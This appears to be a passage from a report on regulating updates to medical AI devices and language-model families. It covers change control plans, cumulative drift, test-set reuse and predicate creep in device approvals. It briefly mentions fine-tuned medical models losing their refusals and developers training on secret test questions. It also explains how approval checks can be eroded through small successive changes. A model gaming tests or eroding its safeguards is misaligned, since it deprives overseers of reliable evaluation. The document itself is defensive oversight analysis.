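Across all 300 patients, sensitivity rose by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1) and specificity by 1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7). Version 2 passed because both intervals stay well above −10. Both also include zero, so the study does not show that version 2 is better. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are modest and not statistically significant, but they still write of "better diagnostic assessments for patients".

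The two versions gave the same answer for 290 of the 300 patients. Based on the totals in the table, version 2 was right about eight of the other ten and version 1 about two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. The paper reports a p-value of 1.00, but for a different test, of whether the versions diagnose the disease equally often. Both gave 63 positive answers, which doesn't show which is more accurate.

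Across all 300 patients, the confidence intervals lie above both floors. For the thin-slice scans, the interval for specificity runs from 76.0% to 90.4%, so the true figure could be below 80%. Both versions did poorly on early disease: each found only 11.8% of cases in patients whose lung capacity was more than 75% of the predicted value.

Ten points is a wide margin for a device with a sensitivity of 41%, because a loss of that size would mean missing about a quarter of the patients whom version 1 finds. A ten-point loss in specificity would bring it to 76.6%, so the floor is the stricter limit there. The plan tied the margin to the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, which for sensitivity is 31.0%, exactly ten points below the score. An overseer should be wary of this method, because a maker that tests its first version on fewer patients gets a wider margin for the second. Here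 the interval is wide because the study included only 83 patients with the disease, and four times as many would have roughly halved its width. An overseer would do better to start from the number of extra missed diagnoses that doctors would accept.

Version 2 would also have passed with the stricter two-point margin from the hospital example, because the lower ends of the intervals were −1.2 and −0.5. However, the comparison was slightly easier to pass than it looks, because 29 patients lacked the lung measurement and received version 1's answer from both versions.

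The study's main weakness is that IMVARIA ran it and reused data from the patients whose results had helped version 1 win authorization, so the developers already knew how version 1 had performed on this group. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will keep such knowledge from biasing the results. The data also date from 2005 to 2018, and 85.7% of the patients were white, so the results may not hold for the people a hospital scans today. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues recognize that this was not an independent validation, but argue that using a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision. They are right about the efficiency, and an overseer could keep most of it by requiring developers to compare versions on the old set and check the results on a smaller set of data from recent patients, held by someone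 else.

The hospital firm could use the same fallback and send any request that lacks necessary information to the reference version. But Fibresolve is much easier to test than a language model. It gives a yes-or-no answer, so it can be wrong in only two ways, and sensitivity and specificity measure both.

### Objections to the plans

Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, object that a plan covers only the changes a maker can foresee when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee what will change. A plan can't accommodate a model that keeps learning from new data in whatever direction the data lead, or an agent that searches a medical database whose contents change every day. They add that, in US makers' experience, a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.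 One of the paper's authors works for the device maker Philips, which would benefit from looser rules, but the paper's description of these plans is accurate.

The limit is hard to avoid, because the overseer gives up its later review only if it knows in advance what will change and how the maker will test it. A plan can still be fairly flexible. The FDA will consider automatic updates, and suggests that makers set boundaries on how far these may go. A maker can still apply in the ordinary way for an improvement it didn't foresee, as it would without a plan. For the hospital firm, the most likely change of this kind is a new base model, which already requires a new review under the firm's boundary.

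Some critics think the FDA is stricter than Congress intended. In 2024 the agency published draft guidance on plans for all kinds of devices. Lenz, Baumhardt and Javitt (2024), in *Indeterminate Change*, point out that the draft would allow changes to a 510(k) device that significantly modify an existing risk, but generally not those that introduce a new one, a distinction that Section 515C does not make. In one of the draft's examples, a plan could not include a significant redesign of the circuit board in a patient monitor, although Lenz and colleagues doubt that the redesign would create any new risk. Another example, a device whose dimensions fall within a range the FDA has already authorized, would probably not have needed a new submission even without a plan.

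Their reading of the statute is persuasive, and the circuit-board example looks too cautious. But excluding new risks makes sense as a general rule. A protocol can test for a risk only if someone has identified it, and a change can bring risks its makers did not expect, as happened when the medical models lost their refusals after harmless training. If a maker can name the new risk and propose a good test for it, the case for excluding the change is much weaker.

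The limited public record is a more serious problem. More than a quarter of the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined did not publicly report all four elements. Information about the devices themselves is often limited too. Almarie and colleagues found that only 29.2% of the 2024 summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% reported patients' race or ethnicity. A hospital that buys such a device may know that the device can change, but not how much worse it could become before the maker has to stop. The FDA recommends that public documents summarize the planned changes, the test methods and the performance a new version must reach, excluding trade secrets. A pass mark such as Fibresolve's ten-point margin reveals little about how the software works, so secrecy is a weak reason for withholding it.

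Even less is public about what makers have done under their plans. Labelling should describe each change and the evidence for it, and in Dabek's sample 70% of the plans with a notification scheme used labelling or instructions for this purpose, while 18% used release notes. These sources don't report how many updates makers have released, how many failed their tests, or how often patients came to harm afterwards, partly because plans are new and few. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether the plans are safe in practice. The Fibresolve paper isn't enough to judge by, because makers are more likely to publish an update that went well. An overseer of a model family could avoid this problem by requiring, as a condition of approval, a public entry for every release with its test scores.

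### Plans outside the United States

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding PCCPs to the EU's medical device rules, as part of a wider reform. At present, an update that a maker planned in advance may not need a new assessment under the AI Act but can still need one under the device rules if it counts as a significant change. Freyer and colleagues report that the cost of reassessment leads many makers to sell a model that never changes. They welcome the proposal but want guidance on what evidence a plan needs and when a change outside the plan should lead to a new assessment. The reform was still before the European Parliament in late August 2026.

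Japan has had a comparable scheme, called IDATEN, since 2020. The regulator confirms a maker's change plan, and the maker then notifies the regulator before carrying out each change. This takes a little more work than the US procedure, but the regulator always knows which version is on the market. The UK's regulator, the MHRA, published guiding principles for such plans with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023 and has announced that it intends to cover them in its own rules.

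These schemes may become more alike. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national agencies coordinate their rules, has finalized a document on how regulators can adopt PCCPs and what a manufacturer's plan should contain (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). A shared format would let a manufacturer write one plan for several countries, though each regulator would still decide which changes to allow.

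## How approved changes add up

Fibresolve's plan allowed version 2 to be up to ten percentage points worse than version 1. If the maker then tested version 3 against version 2 by the same rule, version 3 could pass while being twenty points worse than version 1. Cumulative drift is the distance from the reference version that builds up this way. A model family is more exposed to it than most devices because models are easy to update. A firm that retrains its models every month makes sixty updates in five years.

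### How far a series of passes can fall

Suppose a diagnostic tool starts with a sensitivity of 55%. The margin is ten points, and the overseer may add an absolute floor of 30%. Both figures come from Fibresolve's plan. The table shows how low the true sensitivity can fall under each rule, and the loss in points, if every update loses as much as the rule allows.

| Each update must stay within ten points of | After 1 update | After 3 updates | After 5 updates |
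|---|---|---|---|
| The previous version | 45% (−10) | 25% (−30) | 5% (−50) |
| The previous version, with a 30% floor | 45% (−10) | 30% (−25) | 30% (−25) |
| The reference version, with or without the floor | 45% (−10) | 45% (−10) | 45% (−10) |

If each update is compared with the previous version, the tool could go from missing 45 patients in 100 to missing 95 if there were no floor. The 30% floor limits this to 70 missed in 100, but the tool would then miss almost half of the patients it used to find. Comparing each update with the reference version instead keeps the total permitted loss at ten points, however many updates the maker releases.

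These worst cases are unlikely, because a version that is truly ten points worse has only about a 2.5% chance of passing, but smaller losses pass easily. The published interval for Fibresolve's sensitivity implies a standard error of about 2.6 points. At that precision, a version that is truly two points worse than its predecessor passes about 86% of the time. If each version is tested on new patients, there is about a 47% chance that five such versions in a row all pass, leaving the tool ten points worse than the original.

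Testing on more patients doesn't solve the problem. A version that is truly eight points worse passes about 12% of the time in a test as precise as Fibresolve's. With sixteen times as many patients, it passes about 86% of the time, because the larger test is precise enough to confirm that the loss is less than ten points.

If each update is compared only with the original version, a tool that has improved to 75% could still fall to 45% in one update. Adding a comparison with the latest version, as the FDA recommends, prevents a sudden drop, but three updates could still lower the tool to 45%. If each update has to stay within ten points of every version approved so far, the tool can't fall below 65%.

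### The bio-creep simulations

In drug trials, statisticians call this problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the previous one, the drugs can gradually get worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether bio-creep would also affect medical software under the automatic approvals that the FDA was then considering.

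They treat approval as online hypothesis testing, in which tests arrive one after another and a developer can use earlier results to plan the next proposal. At each time point, the developer proposes a new version, which may be good or bad. The test assumes the version is unacceptable and approves it only if data from later patients contradict that assumption. A version is acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one.

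A bad approval is the approval of a version that is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. Feng and colleagues define two ways to limit such errors:

- The bad approval count is the expected number of bad approvals within a window, such as the last 15 time points.
- The bad approval and benchmark ratios allow more errors if the product is improving. A benchmark is an approved version that tests have shown to be better than the previous benchmark. The first ratio is bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks), and the second is wrongly declared benchmarks / (1 + new benchmarks).

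Two bad approvals and three new benchmarks give a ratio of 2/4, or 0.5. Dividing by the number of approvals instead would let a developer improve its ratio by alternating between two almost identical models.

To keep the count low, the policy has an error budget, which was 0.2 per window in the simulations. Each test uses an amount of the budget equal to its chance of passing a bad version, and that amount becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. Under the ratio policy, each new benchmark also adds to the budget.

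The simulated product was a yes-or-no classifier with a five-point margin on both sensitivity and specificity. In the first simulation, every proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each step looked acceptable, but after two steps both measures were down by 1.25 points. In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 time points, then switched between worsening and improving every ten. The table gives the average final sensitivity over 50 runs. Specificity was always within half a point of it.

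| Policy | Compares each proposal with | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing, and rejects all | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing, and approves all | Not reported | 71.1% |
| Baseline | The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Bad approval count | Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Bad approval and benchmark ratios | Every approved version | 77.7% | 79.9% |

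Each simple policy failed in one of the simulations. Reset approved about nine updates during the steady decline and lost seven points. In the second simulation, the first version was weak, so Baseline could approve a version much worse than the one it replaced. It approved about 42 updates, with an average of 6.3 bad approvals in its worst window. The two policies with error budgets did well in both simulations.

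Stricter approval policies slow improvement. In another simulation, the developer retrained a model on a growing set of patient data. Every policy that allowed updates raised sensitivity from 57% to about 95% by the end. Averaged over the whole run, however, sensitivity was 92.2% with blind approval and 82.5% with the bad approval count, because good updates had to wait for enough evidence.

Feng and colleagues designed the steady decline to cause bio-creep, so it shows that bio-creep can occur but not how often real developers would cause it. But a firm could produce such a decline without bad intentions if it kept simplifying its model to save money.

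### When the patients change

These error limits assume that the patient population stays much the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated conditions in which the ranking of the versions kept changing, so past results poorly predicted which version would do better next. Under those conditions, the bad approval count policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original version.

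Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, uses a different measure for this case, called cumulative risk. It is the average loss over the whole period from whichever version was in use, where a loss is a score for how wrong a prediction was. The software can also abstain, for example by passing the patient to a doctor, which counts as a fixed loss δ. Feng's method runs several approval policies side by side, from cautious to permissive, including one that always abstains, and gives more weight to those with lower losses so far.

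The method keeps the expected average loss below δ plus a chosen margin. Guarantees of this kind tend to be loose, as a classical one shows. With m policies, T time points and a learning rate λ, which controls how quickly the weights move, the average loss is at most

(λδ + ln m / T) / (1 − e^(−λ)).

For δ = 0.15, ten policies and 50 time points, this bound is lowest at λ = 0.7, where it is 0.30. Software that abstained every time would have a loss of only 0.15, half of what the guarantee permits. The guarantee is weak because it holds even if an opponent deliberately changes the patients to make the software fail. Feng criticizes earlier updating methods on the same grounds, saying that their error limits are too wide to be useful over realistic periods and that they approve good updates too slowly. These methods are also guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best available sequence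 of versions, which could itself be poor.

Feng gets a better guarantee by assuming a limit on how much the patients can change between time points. The same 0.30 guarantee then holds with a learning rate almost three times as high, so good updates reach users sooner. But the overseer has to know that limit in advance, and in Feng's simulations the margin still allowed an average loss 60% above the loss from abstaining. The loss in a single month can also be much higher than the average.

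Feng's tests on real data illustrate the risk of freezing a model. On ten years of intensive-care records, the loss of an unchanged model that predicted deaths rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Feng's method averaged a loss of about 0.08. Approving every quarterly update without checking it did slightly better, at 0.075, but would have offered no protection from a bad update. On Yelp reviews from 2008 to 2018, an unchanged model's average error in predicting the star rating from the text rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars.

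### Using the same test set again

A developer can also accumulate errors by testing every update on the same cases. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), which has four co-authors from the FDA, describes a simulation in which a developer tried 50 changes on one set of 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer learned only whether each change had passed, and when one did, made further changes in the same direction.

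Without a correction for repeated testing, the developer had a 75% chance of getting at least one inferior version approved. The paper measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it. By the end, AUC appeared from the tests to have risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average, because the developer had fitted the model to the quirks of those 100 patients. With the corrections, the chance of approving any inferior version stayed at the intended 10%.

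The size of the correction depends on how freely the developer can react to results. If a developer plans ten changes in advance, the correction has to allow for ten tests. If each change depends on the earlier results, there are two possible second changes, four possible third changes and so on, for a total of 1,023. The developer will make only ten of these, but the overseer can't know in advance which ten.

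Suppose an overseer accepts a 2.5% chance of approving any version that is worse than the margin allows, and divides that 2.5% equally among the possible tests. The table shows roughly how many cases the test set needs to give a version that is truly as good as the reference a 90% chance of passing.

| Tests on one set of cases | Budget for each test | Cases needed, relative to a single test |
|---|---|---|
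| 1 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 10, planned in advance | 0.25% | 1.6 times |
| 400, planned in advance | 0.006% | 2.5 times |
| 10, each depending on earlier results | 0.002% | 2.7 times |

The third row would cover ten updates to all forty hospital versions. Using a fresh set of cases for each update would take ten times as many cases as a single test. Reusing one larger set would take far fewer, provided the overseer fixes the number of tests at the start.

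An equal division is also wasteful. Feng and colleagues propose procedures that pass the share of the budget used on a successful test to later tests. The best of them also has the developer write an updating plan in advance, and a version that resembles the planned one is easier to approve. In a simulation with 800 cases and 15 tests, where most of the updates were good, this procedure approved 5.5 updates on average and reached a final AUC of 0.80, compared with two updates and 0.75 for an equal division.

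All of this depends on telling the developer only "pass" or "fail", since detailed scores would reveal more about the test cases. That conflicts with publishing test scores for every release. The overseer could instead see the scores immediately, tell the developer only the verdict, and publish the scores when it retires the test set.

Old sets must be retired in any case, because they no longer represent current patients. The approval itself could also expire. Feng and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their two policies with error budgets could not control errors indefinitely without greatly slowing the approval of good updates. As one possible solution, they mentioned a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between. If the current version becomes the new reference version at each renewal, however, the family can lose another full margin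 before the next one. Chains of US device clearances carry a similar risk, and some have ended in recalls. It would be safer for the overseer to keep the old reference version's results and replace that version only with one that is at least as good.

### The EU rule against splitting changes

Another way around a limit is to divide a large change into small ones. EU law has prohibited this since 2014 for the internal models that banks use to estimate credit risk. These models determine a bank's risk-weighted exposure, which is the value of its loans adjusted for risk. A bank with a lower risk-weighted exposure can hold less capital, so it has a reason to prefer model changes that reduce that figure.

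The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes by how much they reduce this figure:

| Fall in risk-weighted exposure | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| At least 15% for the loans the model covers | Get permission |
| At least 1.5% for the whole banking group | Get permission |
| At least 5% for the loans the model covers | Notify the supervisor two months in advance |
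| Less than any of these | Report the change afterwards, at least once a year |

Some types of change need permission or advance notice whatever their effect on the figure. Under Article 3, a bank must not split one material change into several smaller ones, and if it is unsure how to classify a change, it must choose the stricter category.

The rule covers a single change split into parts, but not separate changes that add up. The bank measures each change against the position just before it, and the articles set no limit on the total. Five unrelated changes that each reduce the figure by 14% would together reduce it by 53%, though none would reach the 15% threshold. The supervisor would receive advance notice of all five and could object, but it would have to calculate their combined effect itself.

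The European Commission last amended the regulation in 2015, and that version was still current in July 2026. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has proposed a revision, which still needs the Commission's endorsement. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would keep the thresholds but require permission for fewer types of change. According to the EBA, requests for permission had strained supervisors and delayed improvements to models. A few fundamental changes, such as replacing a simple regression with a neural network, would still need permission whatever their effect.

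The draft also defines what counts as one change. A bank must assess modifications together if it makes them at the same time or if they are of the same kind. For example, changing how it accounts for money recovered from collateral, first for some types of collateral and later for others, counts as one change. If a change takes more than a year, the bank can notify the supervisor of a phased plan and then measure each phase separately. This exception is practical, but it makes the thresholds easier to avoid for a bank that is willing to wait.

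An overseer of a model family could adopt the definition almost unchanged. If the hospital firm moves cardiology to a new record format in March and paediatrics in June, that is one change. But when a change affects several models, the draft has the bank measure the effect on each one separately, and the overseer should not copy this. Suppose a group has ten models that each account for a tenth of its exposure, and one change reduces each model's figure by 10%. Each model then takes 1% off the group's total, which is below both thresholds for permission, although the total has fallen by 10%. For a family with a shared base model, the overseer needs to add the effects together.

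Under another rule in the draft, a bank would have to give advance notice if it made its own checks on a model clearly more lenient, for instance by dropping a test without replacing it, but could report stricter checks afterwards. The hospital firm could usefully follow the same rule when it changes its pass marks or scoring program.

### Language models with many outcomes

Comparing every update with a frozen reference version also works for language models, whether the measure is accuracy, L1 distance or the share of changed decisions. If each update may change 5% of decisions outside the intended job, and the firm compares it with the previous version instead, five updates could change almost 25% of those decisions.

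The definition of an acceptable update works less well. Feng and colleagues required non-inferiority on every measure and an improvement on at least one, which is reasonable when there are only two measures. A hospital model might have twenty, including missed allergies, wrong doses, refusals of dangerous requests and errors in Spanish. An update could improve slightly on one, worsen by almost the full allowed margin on the other nineteen, and still count as acceptable. The overseer would therefore do better to limit the losses than to count improvements.

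Requiring a pass on all twenty measures makes it harder for a good version to be approved, though no easier for a bad one, since a single failure stops it. If a good version has a 90% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, its chance of passing all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. To raise this to 90%, the firm would need almost twice as many cases for each measure. If the firm combined the measures into one average score instead, a rise in writing quality could hide a rise in wrong doses. A better compromise is to compare a new version with the best result of any approved version on the few measures where errors could injure someone, and to allow a wider margin against the reference version on the rest.

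Keeping test questions secret is also harder. If the firm's servers run the model during the test, the firm gets a copy of every question and can train on them, so telling it only "pass" or "fail" no longer protects the test set. The overseer should run the model file on its own machines or use new questions each time.

An error budget covers only behaviour that is measured. A series of updates could gradually weaken a behaviour that no test covers, such as telling the reader when a record is incomplete. For language models, this is the best reason to let approvals expire. At renewal, reviewers can compare the current version's answers with the reference version's and look for differences that the tests were not designed to find.

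## Chains of device approvals and their loopholes

The drift that Feng and colleagues simulated has occurred in real medical devices, because US makers have long been able to sell a new device based on an earlier one's approval. Some heart implants and artificial hips reached patients this way without any clinical testing and then failed unusually often.

### Supplements to an original approval

Premarket approval of a high-risk device such as a pacemaker normally rests on clinical data. To change the device, the maker files a supplement to that approval. In *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) found 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements for pacemakers and implantable defibrillators in FDA records from 1979 to 2012, with a median of 50 supplements per approval. Approvals stayed in use for a median of 15 years, and 37% of supplements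 changed the device's design.

The evidence a maker needs depends on the type of supplement. The table's descriptions come from the FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*, and the shares, which are for the heart devices, come from Cardiovascular Business.

| Supplement | Typical change | Evidence and review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel-track | Significant change in design or performance, or a new use | Substantial clinical data and a full review | 0.3% |
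| 180-day | Significant change in design, materials, software or labelling | In-depth review, but usually only new preclinical tests | 26% |
| Real-time | Minor change in design, software, sterilization or labelling | Joint review by the FDA and the maker, usually without a new clinical study | 23% |
| Special | Labelling or manufacturing change that improves safety | An explanation of the change, which the maker may introduce before approval | 2% |
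| 30-day notice | Change in manufacturing method | The maker may go ahead after 30 days unless the FDA objects | 47% |

Only 15 of the 5,829 supplements took the panel-track route. For 180-day supplements, the FDA generally assumes that the clinical data behind the original approval still apply to the changed device. Rome and colleagues checked 64 of these supplements from 2010 to 2012 and found that 15 included new clinical data. The FDA's assumption is reasonable for one change but becomes much less so after dozens. By 2012, twelve years had passed since the last original approval of a defibrillator system with leads (wires) that run through a vein, and every later model had been approved through a supplement.

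A maker can avoid filing a new original application by splitting a large change into small ones. The FDA may require such an application if a design change is big enough to create a new generation of the device, but a maker that makes the same change in thirty steps may never propose a change of that size. Rome and colleagues suggested that expert panels could review these devices again every five to seven years.

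Another loophole is that the maker is the first to judge whether a change affects safety or effectiveness. A change that affects neither needs no supplement. The maker mentions it in an annual report or, if it is minor enough, only records it in its own files. The FDA's examples of such changes are harmless, such as merging two written procedures into one, but a software firm could easily file a risky change to an agent's instructions in the same way.

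### The Sprint Fidelis lead

A lead connects a defibrillator to the heart. In December 1993 the FDA approved Medtronic's Transvene lead, according to Innolitics' copy of the agency's data, *MEDTRONIC(R) TRANSVENE LEAD SYSTEM*. In 2004 the agency approved a thinner lead, the Sprint Fidelis, through a 180-day supplement to the same approval. Maisel points out in *Semper Fidelis* that the FDA relied on bench tests and had no clinical data. Doctors liked the lead because it was thin and easy to implant, and over the next three years they used it with 90% of Medtronic's defibrillators.

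Medtronic recalled the Sprint Fidelis lead in October 2007, after 268,000 implants worldwide, because it was prone to fracture. A fracture can make the defibrillator give unnecessary shocks or stop it from working. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Medtronic Sprint Fidelis Lead* (2007) lists the cause as "Device Design". *Transvenous Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillator (ICD) Lead Performance* (Providência, Kramer and colleagues, 2015) pooled 17 studies and found that three leads still on the market failed at a rate of 0.29–0.45% a year, while the rate for Sprint Fidelis was more than two percentage points higher. The rate for St. Jude Medical's Riata, another thin lead, was about one percentage point higher than for the three. The FDA had approved Riata through a real-time supplement, which is meant for minor changes.

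In a letter to doctors, *Sprint Fidelis® Model 6949 Lead Performance* (2009), Medtronic reported 13 deaths in which a lead fracture was a possible or likely factor. Four of them were associated with surgery to remove the lead. The company's panel of physicians therefore advised most patients to keep a lead that still worked. A hospital can withdraw a faulty AI model far more easily, though it can't undo decisions staff have already made with its help.

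The loophole here allowed old clinical evidence to count towards a new design. But a small trial might not have revealed the problem. If 2.4% of the leads failed each year, there would be about one failure on average in a trial that followed 100 patients for six months, too few to distinguish the lead from a good one. In a trial of 1,000 patients over a year, there would be about 24, compared with four for an ordinary lead. For a fault this rare, carefully tracking the first few thousand patients might have been the more realistic safeguard.

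The 1993 approval stayed in use after the recall, and FDA records show that it had reached supplement 196 by April 2017. A more recent small-diameter lead from Medtronic, OmniaSecure, instead has its own original approval, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025).

### Whether supplements cause recalls

*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) looked for a general pattern beyond the Sprint Fidelis case. It covered 373 devices that received original approval from 2008 to 2019 and their 10,776 supplements. Makers recalled 97 of the devices by the end of 2021. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall (95% confidence interval 15% to 44%) and a 32% higher risk of the most serious class of recall. Both estimates adjust for the number of panel-track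 supplements and for whether the device was cardiovascular.

It is unclear exactly what the 28% measures. It may not be the effect of a single extra supplement a year, because the team fitted its model to the square root of the cumulative number of supplements. On that scale, one step takes a device from 4 supplements to 9, or from 25 to 36.

The study also can't show that the changes caused the recalls, as Dubin and colleagues acknowledge. A widely used device may get both more improvements and more reports of faults. Faults could also have led to the changes, since a maker that finds a fault will often file a supplement to fix it. The model counts repeated recalls of the same device, so supplements filed for repairs after one recall add to the number before the next.

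The timing of the recalls suggests that many faults were there from the start. Half of the recalled devices had their first recall within 1.9 years of approval, when a typical device would have had only about five supplements. Two-thirds of all supplements concerned manufacturing processes, but the most common cause of recall was device design, at 29%.

Some recalls do result from a change. In 2010 the FDA approved a new design for one part of the HeartMate II heart pump, and in 2012 its maker recalled the pump because that part was coming loose. The FDA's database does not link the two events. Another maker changed the minimum sterilization dose for a device that closes blood vessels, and six weeks later recalled the device over concerns about sterility. Dubin and colleagues could not tell from the public record whether the change caused the recall.

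The study is a good reason to watch heavily modified products closely, but it is weak evidence of how many recalls stricter review of changes would prevent. An overseer of a model family could collect better evidence by requiring every incident report to name the exact variant and list its recent changes.

### Predicates and predicate creep

A 510(k) clearance means only that the FDA considers a device at least as safe and effective as its predicate, which may itself lack clinical evidence.

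Suppose a company tests a hand-held surgical cutter in patients. A second device uses the same blade with an electric motor, a third replaces the blade with ultrasound, and a fourth applies ultrasound to a different organ. Each closely resembles the one before, but the fourth has little in common with the cutter tested in patients. Researchers call this kind of drift predicate creep, and Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) discuss it in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*. The loophole is that each new device can become a standard for the next.

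Lefkovich and Rothenberg traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. They found 50 devices in 15 of the FDA's product codes, which group devices by use and technology. The older ones include ordinary laparoscopes, freezing probes and a positioning system that the FDA classed with operating tables. A new code in the chain is a sign of a new use or technology, so checking for new codes is a quick way to find steps that deserve a closer look, though a new code doesn't show that the step was dangerous.

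Chains can be longer than this. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 and found a median of 33 ancestors over about seven generations, with one mesh having 165. Clearances in such chains can rest on little evidence. In an earlier study of surgical robots that Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite, 7.3% of the clearances included clinical data and 27.9% had no supporting data.

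Creep is easier when the intended use is defined broadly. A new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, but Lefkovich and Rothenberg argue that the FDA has not clearly defined "intended use" and has accepted loose readings of it. The FDA's regulatory description of the robot, "Endoscope and accessories", is the same as for a general laparoscope. If the hospital firm's envelope gave its purpose as "clinical documentation", the firm could move from discharge summaries to referral letters and then to draft prescriptions while staying within the envelope.

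### Metal-on-metal hips

Some artificial hips have a metal ball that moves inside a metal cup. US law put these hips in the highest-risk class of devices, for which Congress intended to require premarket approval. But when Congress created the system in 1976, it let such devices go through 510(k) review temporarily, until the FDA either required premarket approval or moved them to a lower class. In December 2012, 19 types of high-risk device could still use this temporary route.

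The FDA cleared one of these hips, DePuy's ASR XL, in July 2008 without a clinical study. In a 2013 article, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its ancestry through 95 earlier devices going back more than five decades. A surgeon's blog post, *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2018), quotes the article at length.

According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the claim of equivalence rested on three features, including the metal-on-metal joint and the size of the ball. Each feature resembled one in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". The hospital's chain of separately approved AI systems has a similar problem.

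The chain ended with three hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, Ring and Sivash. Their makers had discontinued them long before 2008, and patients with these hips had needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other types. The ASR XL could still rely on them because a maker's voluntary recall doesn't disqualify a predicate, as UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) explains. Only an FDA removal or an adverse court finding disqualifies one. A maker that withdraws a bad product before the FDA or a court acts can therefore keep it available as a predicate for later devices.

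In September 2008, two months after the US clearance, Australia's joint replacement registry reported that patients with the ASR XL needed repeat surgery at a high rate. DePuy recalled the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in 2010. By then the registry for England and Wales had found that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. The registries found the fault by comparing the results of operations, while the US review had compared descriptions of the devices.

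The hospital firm could repeat the mistake with a withdrawn model. Suppose it withdraws its paediatric version after dosing errors, but has already used that version's adapter as the starting point for a neonatal one. The neonatal version may have the same fault, so withdrawing a version should lead to a review of every variant descended from it.

### The Institute of Medicine's verdict and later changes

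A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) that the 510(k) process could not reliably check safety and effectiveness as long as it was based on substantial equivalence. The committee recommended replacing the process instead of amending it further. The report also quotes an FDA working group that considered controls on marketed devices valuable but no substitute for a good review before marketing.

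Congress kept the 510(k) process, and the FDA closed some gaps one at a time. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) reports that the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips in May 2011 to study how their products performed in patients. The FDA ruled out split predicates in guidance in 2014, and in 2016 it began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips. Draft guidance from 2023 recommends avoiding predicates with design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems, but does not forbid them.

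These changes deal with much of what went wrong with the ASR XL, but they leave the committee's main objection unanswered because the legal test is still a comparison with another device. Still, most cleared devices have not had a serious recall. Schmitt (2023) reports in *Higher recall risk for PMA-approved devices with supplements, study suggests* that about 11% of 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018 had a recall in one of the two more serious classes. The process also spares makers from repeating trials for small improvements, and an envelope with a fixed reference version can keep that advantage.

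### Predicates and evidence for AI devices

Nearly all AI devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance. Almarie and colleagues traced the main predicates (the earlier devices used for comparison) of 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2024. The median predicate was only 2.2 years old. A recent predicate is likely to use similar technology, but at that pace a chain would pass through nine generations of devices in twenty years. Of the 141 different predicates, 50 did not use AI, and evidence about those devices can't show how a trained model behaves on scans from an unfamiliar hospital.

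Clinical evidence on the devices themselves is also often missing. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which their makers had recalled.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

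The threefold difference in this table probably exaggerates the benefit of a clinical study. Makers recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other features, the estimated one-year recall risk for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the gap between them.

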